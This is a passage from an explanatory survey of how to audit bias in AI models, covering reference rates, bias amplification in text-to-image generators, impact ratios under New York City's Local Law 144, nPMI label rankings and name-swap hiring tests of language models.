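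An auditor can compare a model with a corrected society, meaning the statistics we would expect if past discrimination had not happened. This avoids a problem with using today's statistics. If only 20% of developers are women partly because employers turned women away, a model that matches this figure passes the effects on to its readers. But nobody can observe what the share would have been otherwise. Two careful researchers could estimate it at 30% and 50%, so a model that portrays 25% of developers as women would be 5 or 25 points too low. An auditor who uses this reference should report a range and explain the historical assumptions behind it.

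### How much of today's gap to accept

Present society, equal shares and a corrected society differ in how much of today's gap between groups the auditor accepts as justified. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, analyse this choice mathematically for decisions about people. They distinguish the quality that matters from the record of it. A university wants to admit students who will succeed, for example, but its records may only show who graduated within six years. A model has disparity amplification if

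gap in the model's outputs > gap in the quality that matters

where each gap is the absolute difference between two groups' rates. Usually nobody can observe the quality itself, so the auditor has to make an assumption about it, which Yeom and Tschantz call a worldview.

Under one worldview, "We're All Equal", the groups don't differ in the quality that matters. The gap on the right is then zero, so a model avoids disparity amplification only if it satisfies demographic parity.

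Another is "What You See Is What You Get", which means that the records are accurate. Under this worldview, a model with equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates can't have disparity amplification. The reason is that a group's selection rate can be written as

selection rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × base rate

If two groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ only because their base rates do. The difference in selection rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so the model can't make the gap between the groups larger.

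Yeom and Tschantz consider both worldviews unrealistic and propose a compromise, in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. A model then passes if

gap in the model's outputs ≤ α × gap in the records

This test needs only selection rates and recorded base rates, so an auditor can use it on unlabelled cases if earlier records are representative of them. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another graduated, and a model predicts that 65% and 50% of new applicants from those groups will. The model's gap is 15 points and the recorded gap is 20. If α, the share of the recorded gap that counts as justified, is 1, the model passes. If α is 0.5, it fails, because only 10 points are justified.

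A wrong choice of α has a cost in either direction. If α is too high, a model can pass and still have disparity amplification. If it is too low, the test rules out the most accurate models. Yeom and Tschantz prove that accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can then be at most

1 − ½ × (true α − assumed α) × recorded gap

If the whole 20-point gap is real but the auditor assumes that only half of it is, no model that passes the audit can be more than 95% accurate.

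The test compares only the sizes of the gaps, so a model that predicted success for 50% of the first group and 65% of the second would get the same result, even though it reverses the recorded gap. Yeom and Tschantz also accept that amplifying a disparity may be fair if it benefits an oppressed group and corrects a historical wrong. They therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

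The same idea applies to stories about developers. In the invented example, today's workforce is 80% men and 20% women, a gap of 60 points. The corrected society has a gap of 20 points, so α is one third. A fictional developer has no true gender to discover, so α here is only the auditor's view of how much of today's gap stories should reproduce, whereas for a university it is an uncertain estimate of how much applicants really differ.

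### When a model should treat groups differently

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a fair model should sometimes treat groups differently. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not women, and Google's Gemini drew public attention when it generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The researchers reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward models for ignoring group differences.

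They also distinguish descriptive questions from normative ones. A descriptive question is about what is true, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. A normative question is about what ought to happen, and its answer depends on values that the test's designer should state. A sentence such as "The woman worked as..." fits neither category because it doesn't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be, so the researchers left such sentences out of their own test.

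When a request is ambiguous, a designer can sometimes avoid choosing a reference by letting the user decide. For example, the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and Google's translation software has offered both.

The test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets of 2,000. Four sets are descriptive and cover religion, occupations, US law and asylum. The other four are normative, and their questions ask which assumption about a person is more harmful, which phrase is more harmful, which groups should get help entering an occupation, and who should avoid certain cultural practices. In each set, half the questions require the model to distinguish between two groups and half require it to treat them alike. One legal question asks which headpiece a shop with a no-headwear rule may forbid at a job interview. The answer is a baseball cap rather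 than a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

The researchers use two measures:

difference awareness = correct choices of group / all questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = correct choices of group / (correct choices of group + choices of a group where both should be treated alike)

Suppose a model chooses the correct group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and also chooses a group in 200 of the 1,000 questions where it should treat them alike. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600 out of 800, or 75%. Random guessing gives about 33% on both.

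Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on two earlier fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 75% on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias nearly always lowered their difference awareness. For instance, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither gender was. Encouraging models to notice differences led them to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

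How convincing the normative scores are depends on the values behind them. Someone who opposes affirmative action, for example, will reject the answers in the affirmative action set. The researchers advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose and not to average across them. Several sets also contain fewer distinct situations than their size suggests. The legal questions, for example, come from 66 situations, each reworded about 15 times.

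Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, 2026) gave the four normative sets to ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6-Luna, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They tried three follow-up prompts, two asking for an unbiased answer and one repeating the question. They also tried a two-step method, in which the model first decides whether group membership matters and then answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5.6-Luna. The last three columns follow from the paper's reported overall accuracy, since each half of a set has 1,000 questions.

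| Question set | Groups differ: default | Groups differ: follow-up prompts | Groups differ: two steps | Treat alike: default | Treat alike: follow-up prompts | Treat alike: two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17 | 1 | 42 | 97 | 98 | 96 |
| Harmful phrases | 27 | 12 | 44 | 92 | 95 | 94 |
| Affirmative action | 77 | 25 | 90 | 44 | 91 | 14 |
| Cultural appropriation | 40 | 12 | 56 | 96 | 100 | 65 |

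After the follow-up prompts, GPT-5.6-Luna treated the groups alike almost regardless of the question, whereas GLM-5.1 improved on both sets of questions about harm. The two-step method helped GPT-5.6-Luna on those two sets with little downside. But on affirmative action, its difference awareness rose from 77% to 90% largely because it favoured one group in nearly every question, including 86% of those where it should have favoured neither. A high score for difference awareness therefore means little without the results for the half of the questions where neither group should be favoured.

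Zhang and colleagues suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. Their results support this only in part. When they replaced GPT-5.6-Luna's first-step answers on harmful phrases with wrong ones, it still correctly answered 43% of the questions where groups differ, compared with 44% when given correct ones, so judging correctly whether the group mattered can't explain much of the improvement. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so they might do better in ordinary use.

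Comparisons of such scores also depend on the formulas used. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses 1,819 questions from the same test, but its counterpart to contextual awareness is accuracy on the questions that require equal treatment. A model that always treats groups alike would score 100% on that measure, while its contextual awareness under the original formula would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

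### Choosing and reporting a reference

An auditor should start with how people will use the outputs, then name the harm to look for. Suppose a publisher wants a language model to draft children's books about different jobs. The harm might be that girls conclude software development isn't for them, and equal shares are a sensible main reference for that harm. If the same model wrote a guide to the current labour market, the main harm would be misinforming readers, and present society would be the better reference.

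The auditor should write down the reference before seeing any results. In the FitBERT experiment, an auditor who chose the reference afterwards could have reported anything from a 12.5-point reduction in bias to a 13.7-point increase. The auditor should also record the groups and, if the reference comes from statistics, the country, year and job categories. If the reference is equal shares, the auditor should specify which gender counts as stereotypical for each occupation.

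The auditor should compare each occupation with at least two references. With the invented figures above, the report on the children's books could say: "Women are 25% of the software developers in these stories, which is 25 percentage points below equal shares and 5 points above their share of the workforce." The publisher can then see that the stories show a larger share of women than the profession has, but still have three male developers for every female one.

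## Comparing a generative model fairly with its training data

An auditor who uses the training data as the reference still has to decide which part of it to use. With an image generator, that decision can determine whether the model appears to amplify bias.

### One model, two answers

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from a written description, or prompt. Its developers had trained it on images from the web and their captions. For each occupation, the researchers compared the percentage of women in the generated images (*G*) with the percentage in the training images (*T*):

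amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

The result is positive if the generated images are further from an even gender split than the training images are. When both sets lean towards the same gender, the result equals that of Zhao and colleagues' original formula.

Suppose women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images. Amplification, measured as the increase in distance from 50%, is then 40 − 25 = 15 points. But in the researchers' example, women are 40% of the engineers whose training captions state a gender and 10% of the rest. The prompt, "A photo of the face of an engineer", doesn't state a gender, so a model that matched its training data perfectly would generate 10% women from it. The fair comparison is therefore with the captions that don't state a gender, and amplification is 40 − 40 = 0.

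The round numbers in the example are illustrative. In the actual measurements, women were 20.6% of the engineers in the training images and at most 2.6% of those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives the 25% and 10% as its example of amplification, but Seshadri and colleagues used them to show how the amplification can disappear.

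### What the 2023 study found

The study covered two early versions of the model, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each of 62 occupations, the researchers generated 500 images with each of four prompts, which asked for a face, a portrait, a person smiling or a person at work. They compared these images with different selections of training images. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points.

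| Training images used as the reference | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random images whose captions mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| The ones among these whose captions don't state a gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| The 500 images whose captions are most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| The ones among these whose captions don't state a gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Removing gendered captions changes the gender balance of the training data because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Women were 17.6% of all mechanics in the training images, but about 9% of those whose captions didn't mention gender.

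Choosing training captions similar to the prompt (its "nearest neighbours") deals with subtler differences. Training captions that mention a president may refer to the head of a cricket board or a basketball team, whereas the model usually depicts a head of state when given the word "president". The researchers used a language model to score each caption's similarity to the prompt and kept the 500 closest.

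The reverse approach, using the original random captions as prompts, reduced average amplification to 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because many of the captions state a gender, and the model generated the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions that don't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate of what the model itself adds.

Some amplification remains unexplained. With the strictest selection of training images, it was 1.11 points for the face prompt in version 1.4, too little to distinguish from zero, but 8.72 points for the portrait prompt. The captions may still differ from the prompts in ways the researchers didn't measure. Another possible source is CLIP, the separate model that Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts. CLIP's training data isn't public.

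The averages also leave out every occupation that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the generated images, because the formula can miss such a reversal. For example, women were 58.6% of dentists in the training images and 41.4% with the face prompt in version 1.4, but the formula gives zero because both figures are 8.6 points from 50%. However, the excluded occupations include some of the largest changes. The share of women fell from 65% to between 5% and 18% among supervisors, depending on the prompt, and rose from 30% to 82% among surgeons with the face prompt. For that prompt, 14 of the 62 occupations changed direction, so the average describes only the other 48.

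The generated images are the same in all four rows of the table, and only the reference changes. Users therefore see the same skew whichever reference is chosen, and people who type "engineer" without a gender still get almost no women. The narrower comparison does suggest a different remedy. If the skew comes from captions that mention gender mainly when it is unusual, developers could rewrite the captions to resemble the prompts people use, as Seshadri and colleagues recommend.

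### Other sources of amplification

Later studies looked for causes other than captions. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. The user can usually set a guidance scale, which controls how closely the image has to follow the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, divide the total bias into two parts:

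guidance bias = share at the chosen scale − share at a reference scale

model bias = share at the reference scale − target share

For an ordinary model, the reference scale is 1, which means no guidance, and the target can be the training data. Suppose women are 30% of the lawyers in the training data, 28% of those generated without guidance and 15% of those generated at the usual guidance scale. The total bias is −15 points, of which −2 come from the model and −13 from guidance.

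A simplified calculation shows why guidance can have such a large effect. In theory, a guidance scale of *w* weights each image by the probability that it fits the prompt, raised to the power *w*. Suppose that without a prompt the model generates equal numbers of men and women, and that an image of a man is 1.5 times as likely to fit the word "lawyer". The ratio of men to women is then 1.5 to the power *w*, so men are 60% of lawyers at a scale of 1, 77% at 3 and 94% at 7. If images of men and women fitted the prompt equally well, changing the scale would not change the ratio.

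Real models only approximate this, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in FLUX.2, a much newer image generator, where bias grew with the guidance scale. They also tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had trained to be fair at one guidance scale, and found that its gender balance changed at other scales.

The number of steps matters too. In experiments with coloured digits, *How I Met Your Bias* found that the same trained model could weaken or strengthen the bias in its training data depending on these settings. Stable Diffusion 2.1 portrayed between 94.9% and 98.7% of lawyers as men, depending on the number of steps. The researchers didn't call this amplification, because finding the comparable rate in the training data would have required matching captions to the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues varied the text, not these settings, so the findings are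 compatible. Guidance could account for some of the amplification they couldn't explain.

Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, used no captions or prompts. They trained models of different depths on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 58.3% of the people are women. Women made up 59.7% of the faces generated by a model with two encoding blocks (groups of layers that compress the image) and 71.2% of those from a model with six. A two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one produced 59.2%, so size alone didn't cause the increase. The researchers suggest that deeper models blend more training images, and a blend of mostly female faces tends to look female.

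Caption mismatch can't explain this result because there were no captions. The result therefore contradicts any general claim that amplification in image generators is only an error of comparison, but it doesn't overturn the finding that matching the text removed most of the measured amplification in Stable Diffusion.

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller changes on the same photographs, also without prompts. For clear-cut attributes such as gender and wearing glasses, the average change in either direction was 0.71 points in the largest diffusion model. The smaller model had larger changes, which seems to conflict with Hakemi and colleagues' result. Both results could be right, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues varied the network's width, while Hakemi and colleagues varied its depth.

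*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in a public set of web images. For many words describing people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", it compared the share of women in images captioned with the word to the share in images that Stable Diffusion generated from it. A linear fit between the two shares explained 64% of the variation between words for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4.

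This is strong evidence that the model's associations follow the data, but it doesn't mean that amplification causes the remaining 36% or so of the variation. If a model doubled every word's distance from 50%, the points would lie exactly on a straight line and the data would account for 100% of the variation, despite the amplification. An auditor would need the slope of the line to detect it. The comparison also included captions that state a gender, and the image set only resembles the one used to train Stable Diffusion.

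### Errors in reading gender from images

Generated people have no recorded gender, so researchers usually have a classifier judge it from appearance. Let *p* be the true share of images that people would label as women, *a* the share of those images that the classifier gets right, and *b* the share of images of men that it gets right. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, show that on average

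measured share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

and so

*p* = (measured share − (1 − *b*)) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

The correction was tested on Stable Diffusion images that people had labelled by hand. For one prompt, 18.6% of the images showed women. A classifier with an average accuracy of 98.7% estimated 20.3%, and the correction brought the estimate to 18.7%. Most of the images showed men, so mistaking even a few of them for women noticeably raised the small count of women.

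When comparing a model's outputs with its training data, it matters most that the classifier has the same error rates on both sets of images. In the engineer example, women make up 25% of the training images and 10% of the outputs. If the classifier is right for 98% of women and 95% of men in both sets, it would report 28.25% and 14.3%, so the measured amplification would be about 14 points instead of 15. Equal error rates shrink the measured amplification slightly but don't create it where there is none.

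A classifier whose error rates differ between the training photographs and the generated images can make a model appear to amplify bias when it doesn't. Suppose women are 25% of both sets, and the classifier correctly labels 98% of the women in each. It correctly labels 95% of the men in the training photographs, some of which are blurred, and 99% of the men in the cleaner generated images. It would then report 28.25% women in the training set and 25.25% in the outputs, an apparent amplification of 3 points. That is not far below the 4.35 points that remained in Seshadri and colleagues' analysis.

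As precautions, they kept only images with a single face and a gender prediction of at least 90% confidence, and had seven people check 200 images. The classifier agreed with the majority on 98% of these. However, the 200 included both training and generated images, so the 98% doesn't show whether the classifier was equally accurate on both kinds.

Some errors could also follow the stereotype under study. Girrbach and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes guessed gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. If a classifier labels people in hard hats as men, it will undercount women in images of builders. Errors about race are even harder to correct, because there may be no reliable label to check them against. Their classifier agreed with people's judgements only moderately, but two people agreed with each other hardly any better.

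Attributes without a clear boundary have a similar problem. Many faces are close to the line between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in the images can move many of them across it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found an average change of 3.25 points for such attributes in CelebA, over four times the average for clear-cut ones.

### Checks for a valid comparison

The auditor should first read a sample of the training captions next to the prompts. If the prompts don't state a gender, the main reference should be captions that also don't state one and that use the occupation in the same sense. Reporting the result for all captions as well shows readers how much this selection affects the result.

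The auditor should use several prompts that resemble what users write, and report the results for each separately. Women were 9% of attorneys when version 1.4 was asked for portraits and 65% when it was asked for attorneys "at work". Even near-synonyms can produce very different results. When Teo and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photo with the face of "one person", 23% of the results were women, compared with 55% for "a person".

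The report should also state the model version, guidance scale and number of steps. Running the same prompts without guidance, where the software allows it, helps separate what the model learned from what the settings added. The comparison should still include the settings people use, since those produce the images they see.

The same classifier should label both sets, and people should check its labels on a random sample from each. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took their reference images from a set that the classifier hadn't been trained on, because a classifier may be unusually accurate on images it has already seen. If the error rates differ between the sets, the auditor can correct each set's share separately before calculating amplification. The auditor should also check whether the filters for blurred or hidden faces discard more women than men.

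Finally, the auditor should list the occupations that changed direction and give a margin of error. With 500 training images and 500 generated ones, the 15-point difference for engineers has a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points from sampling alone. An average over dozens of occupations is more precise, but a 4-point difference for a single occupation could easily be due to chance.

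## Tests that use only the model's outputs

Measuring bias amplification requires a reference rate, which can be hard to choose. An auditor can avoid choosing one by comparing a model's outputs for different groups. These comparisons also require no labels, so auditors and regulators often rely on them, especially in hiring.

### Impact ratios

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

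In the United States, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a long-standing guideline known as the four-fifths rule (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination, and the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Its future is also uncertain. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo of June 2026 argued against enforcement based on disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on groups regardless of intent.

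The ratio doesn't show how many percentage points separate two groups. Selection rates of 5% and 4% give a ratio of 0.8, and so do rates of 100% and 80%. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If 95% of one group and 90% of another pass a screening, the ratio of pass rates is about 0.95, although people in the second group are twice as likely to fail. An auditor should therefore report the selection rates as well.

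### New York City's hiring law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires impact ratios for certain hiring and promotion tools. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The rules, in force since July 2023, require ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

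If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This comparison can miss a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women's interview rate is a third of men's.

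Ratios for small groups are unstable. In an example in the City of New York's rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%) and 52.2% of white men, a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of these women would raise the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so the auditor could leave these women out.

Missing information about applicants' race or sex adds more uncertainty. In the same example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. To see how much such people could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assume that all *x* of them belong to one group. That group's selection rate must then lie between

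selected / (applicants + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

In the extreme case where all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be between 27% and 66%, and the ratio between 0.51 and 1.27. If the 250 had the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 would be Black and the ratio would be between 0.77 and 0.94. Even then, the auditor couldn't tell whether the ratio was above 0.8.

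### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116, of which 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. In audits that disclosed how many applicants this affected, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28% if those applicants resembled the others.

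The audits often used unsuitable data. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real use, and some auditors had generated applicants' scores at random, so their audits couldn't show how the tool treats people.

The law also lets auditors combine data from several jobs and employers, which can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for sales jobs, but 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for office jobs. In each job, the tool selects one sex at half the rate of the other. In the combined data, it selects 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which tools could pass audits while discriminating by race and role.

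Few employers have published an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices about automated tools. The others haven't necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after this problem.

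Published audits may also be unusually favourable. In an early collection of 13 reports, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. According to Consumer Reports, the researchers suspect that employers withhold bad results because publishing them could attract lawsuits. Gerchick and colleagues found that about half of audits contain a low ratio, which is compatible with the 96% figure because each audit reports many ratios.

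The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement of Local Law 144 was "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city had found one.

This may be changing. Another law firm's client alert, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the responsible city department has a new commissioner, more staff and money, and a focus on algorithmic decisions. The rules on hiring tools seem likely to stay the same, since the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists several planned changes to consumer protection rules but none to these. The City of New York's *Local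 Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Choosing which cases to send to the model

An employer can calculate selection rates from its own records, but an outside auditor may have to send cases to the model and collect its answers. Estimating one group's selection rate to within 5 percentage points can take a random sample of about 385 cases. This becomes difficult if there are many groups or the model's owner limits the number of queries.

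Active auditing tries to reduce the number of cases an auditor must send to the model by using earlier answers to choose the next case. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) uses it to estimate the difference between the highest and lowest selection rates among the groups. The method draws on a pool of unlabelled cases and learns how the model's answers differ between groups, without reconstructing the whole model. One version also allows for a model owner who falsifies some answers to hide a gap, as long as the chance of a false answer is below one half.

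The number of queries the method needs depends on how complex the model could be, so the auditor has to make an assumption about the type of model. The method still measures only a gap in selection rates.

### Associations among thousands of labels

An image classifier may choose among thousands of labels, so nobody can decide in advance which ones to check for bias. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to rank them all. It used Open Images, a dataset with nearly 20,000 labels, to look for predicted labels that occurred more with "woman" than with "man".

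They recommend a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information, or nPMI. It starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a group and a label occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = ln [P(group and label) / (P(group) × P(label))]

nPMI = PMI / −ln P(group and label)

Both are zero if the group and label occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. This requires the minus sign, which the formula in Aka and colleagues' appendix omits, so anyone who copies that formula will get results with the opposite sign.

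Suppose a model predicts a label for 1% of images. Women appear in 40% of the images and men in the other 60%. The label occurs with a woman in 0.6% of all images and with a man in 0.4%. Then

women: ln [0.006 / (0.4 × 0.01)] / −ln 0.006 = 0.41 / 5.12 = 0.08

men: ln [0.004 / (0.6 × 0.01)] / −ln 0.004 = −0.41 / 5.52 = −0.07

The gap between them is 0.15, so the label leans towards women.

Normalisation matters when labels differ greatly in frequency. The table compares this label with an invented one that is 40 times as common. The model is 2.25 times as likely to predict each label for an image of a woman as for an image of a man.

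| Label predicted for | Rate for women | Rate for men | Difference in rates | PMI gap | nPMI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of images | 1.5% | 0.67% | 0.83 points | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 40% of images | 60% | 26.7% | 33.3 points | 0.81 | 0.51 |

If an auditor ranks labels by the difference in rates, common labels fill the top. The PMI gap depends only on the ratio of the two rates, which can be very large by chance for rare labels. A label that occurs with 15 women and one man has a high PMI gap, but one more image of a man with that label would halve the ratio. nPMI is a compromise that gives common labels more weight than PMI does without ignoring rare ones.

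The same pattern appeared in Open Images. The 100 labels with the largest differences in rates each occurred in at least 6,104 images, while none of the top 100 by PMI occurred in more than 10,551. The top 100 by nPMI occurred in anywhere from 34 to 270,748 images. For women, they included "Long Hair", with 56,832 images, and a hairstyle called "Dido Flip", with 140. A rare label can still score high on nPMI by chance, so an auditor should look at its images before drawing conclusions.

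A high nPMI can reflect a real pattern rather than a model error, since women in photographs may well have long hair more often than men. Aka and colleagues also used the classifier's own predictions of "man" and "woman", so a classifier that guesses gender from hair would make this association look stronger than it is. The ranking is most useful for choosing which few of the thousands of labels people should check.

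### Changing only the group

Impact ratios and nPMI compare different people or images, so a gap may reflect real differences between them. To rule this out, an auditor can change only what signals a person's group.

Economists used this method on employers long before language models existed. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment in which identical résumés received 50% more callbacks with white-sounding names than with African American-sounding ones.

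In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues applied it to Claude 2.0, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write yes/no questions about 70 decisions, such as whether to make a job offer or approve a loan, where "yes" always favoured the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 70 × 9 × 3 × 5 = 9,450 prompts. In another version, they stated the age but used a name to suggest race and gender.

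For each prompt, they recorded *p*, the model's probability of answering "yes". Their discrimination score compares a group with a baseline, a 60-year-old white man:

discrimination score = average ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)] for the group − the same average for the baseline

The score comes from a regression, but simple averages gave very similar results. A score of 1 corresponds to a rise in the probability of a "yes" from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. The logarithm keeps differences visible when the model nearly always says "yes" and the probability has little room to rise.

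Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and it disadvantaged people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when names suggested race, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. When the model was told that using protected characteristics was illegal and that it should ignore them, the average score fell to about 0.15, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to 54%. Its decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. The score measures how much a model favours a group, but whether it should do so is a question of values, as is the choice of a reference.

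### Hiring audits in 2025 and 2026

More recent audits use far more cases. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models, each on 24,024 pairs of résumés in which one had a Black-associated name and the other a white-associated name. It also tested thirteen models, each on 48,048 male-female pairs. Its main measure is the callback gap, the difference between the two groups in the percentage of "yes" answers.

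Using pairs makes small gaps easier to detect. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for only the white-associated name in 600 of the 24,024 pairs and for only the Black-associated name in 360. The callback gap is 240 / 24,024, or 1 percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.25 points. With unrelated résumés and a "yes" rate near 50%, the margin would be about 0.9 points.

The callback gap also hides changes that cancel out. In this example, the name changed the decision in 960 pairs, or 4%, which is four times the net gap. *AgentFairBench* (2026) recommends reporting the share of changed decisions, the differences in scores and the impact ratio, because each can detect differences the others miss. For example, a model might give one group lower scores without pushing anyone below the threshold.

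Differences in scores can be large. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which used 400 first names, the model Nemotron gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names. If an employer required a score of at least 80 for an interview, the name could decide whether the surgeon got one. The two groups of names differ in both ethnicity and gender, so this comparison alone doesn't show which one mattered. The audit's ten groups form 45 possible pairs, so an auditor who reports the largest difference should check that it isn't due to chance.

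Recent models don't consistently favour men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an earlier study of ten models, which found that seven were significantly biased against male candidates in at least one of three industries. Some, but not all, other studies also found a preference for women. The direction of the bias may depend on the task and on gendered language in the job description, so an auditor should test the model with the employer's own job descriptions and instructions.

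Names are an imperfect way to signal a group because they can also suggest age, social class, religion or a family's country of origin. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gave men and women of the same race the same surname. It describes its results as effects of names, not of people's actual race or gender. Using 40 names per group reduces the influence of any single name, but it doesn't remove an association that most names in the group share, such as a lower social class.

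Another weakness is that the prompts are artificial. Tamkin and colleagues used paragraph-long descriptions, but a real recruiter may upload a full résumé or discuss a candidate with the model over several messages. They warn that this difference could change the results. When they rewrote their prompts in different styles, the direction of the bias stayed the same, but emotional wording made it larger and a formal list of facts made it smaller. They also didn't measure what a person would decide after reading the model's answer.

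Even a perfectly realistic test detects only the model's reaction to what the auditor changes. A résumé may also reveal gender through, for example, a women's college or a career break. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* compared several language models with a commercial hiring model on real résumés with personal information removed. A name test would find nothing in such a system because the models never see the name, but the impact ratio could still be well below 1.

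### When equal outputs hide unequal errors

A tool can select from two groups at equal rates and still have very different error rates for each, as can a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from the other. In this invented example, the tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Selected applicants | 30 | 30 |
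| Selected and qualified | 30 | 15 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 37.5% |

The impact ratio is 1, and nPMI between group and selection is zero. But a qualified applicant in group 2 is only half as likely to be selected as one in group 1. The tool also selects 15 unqualified people from group 2 and none from group 1.

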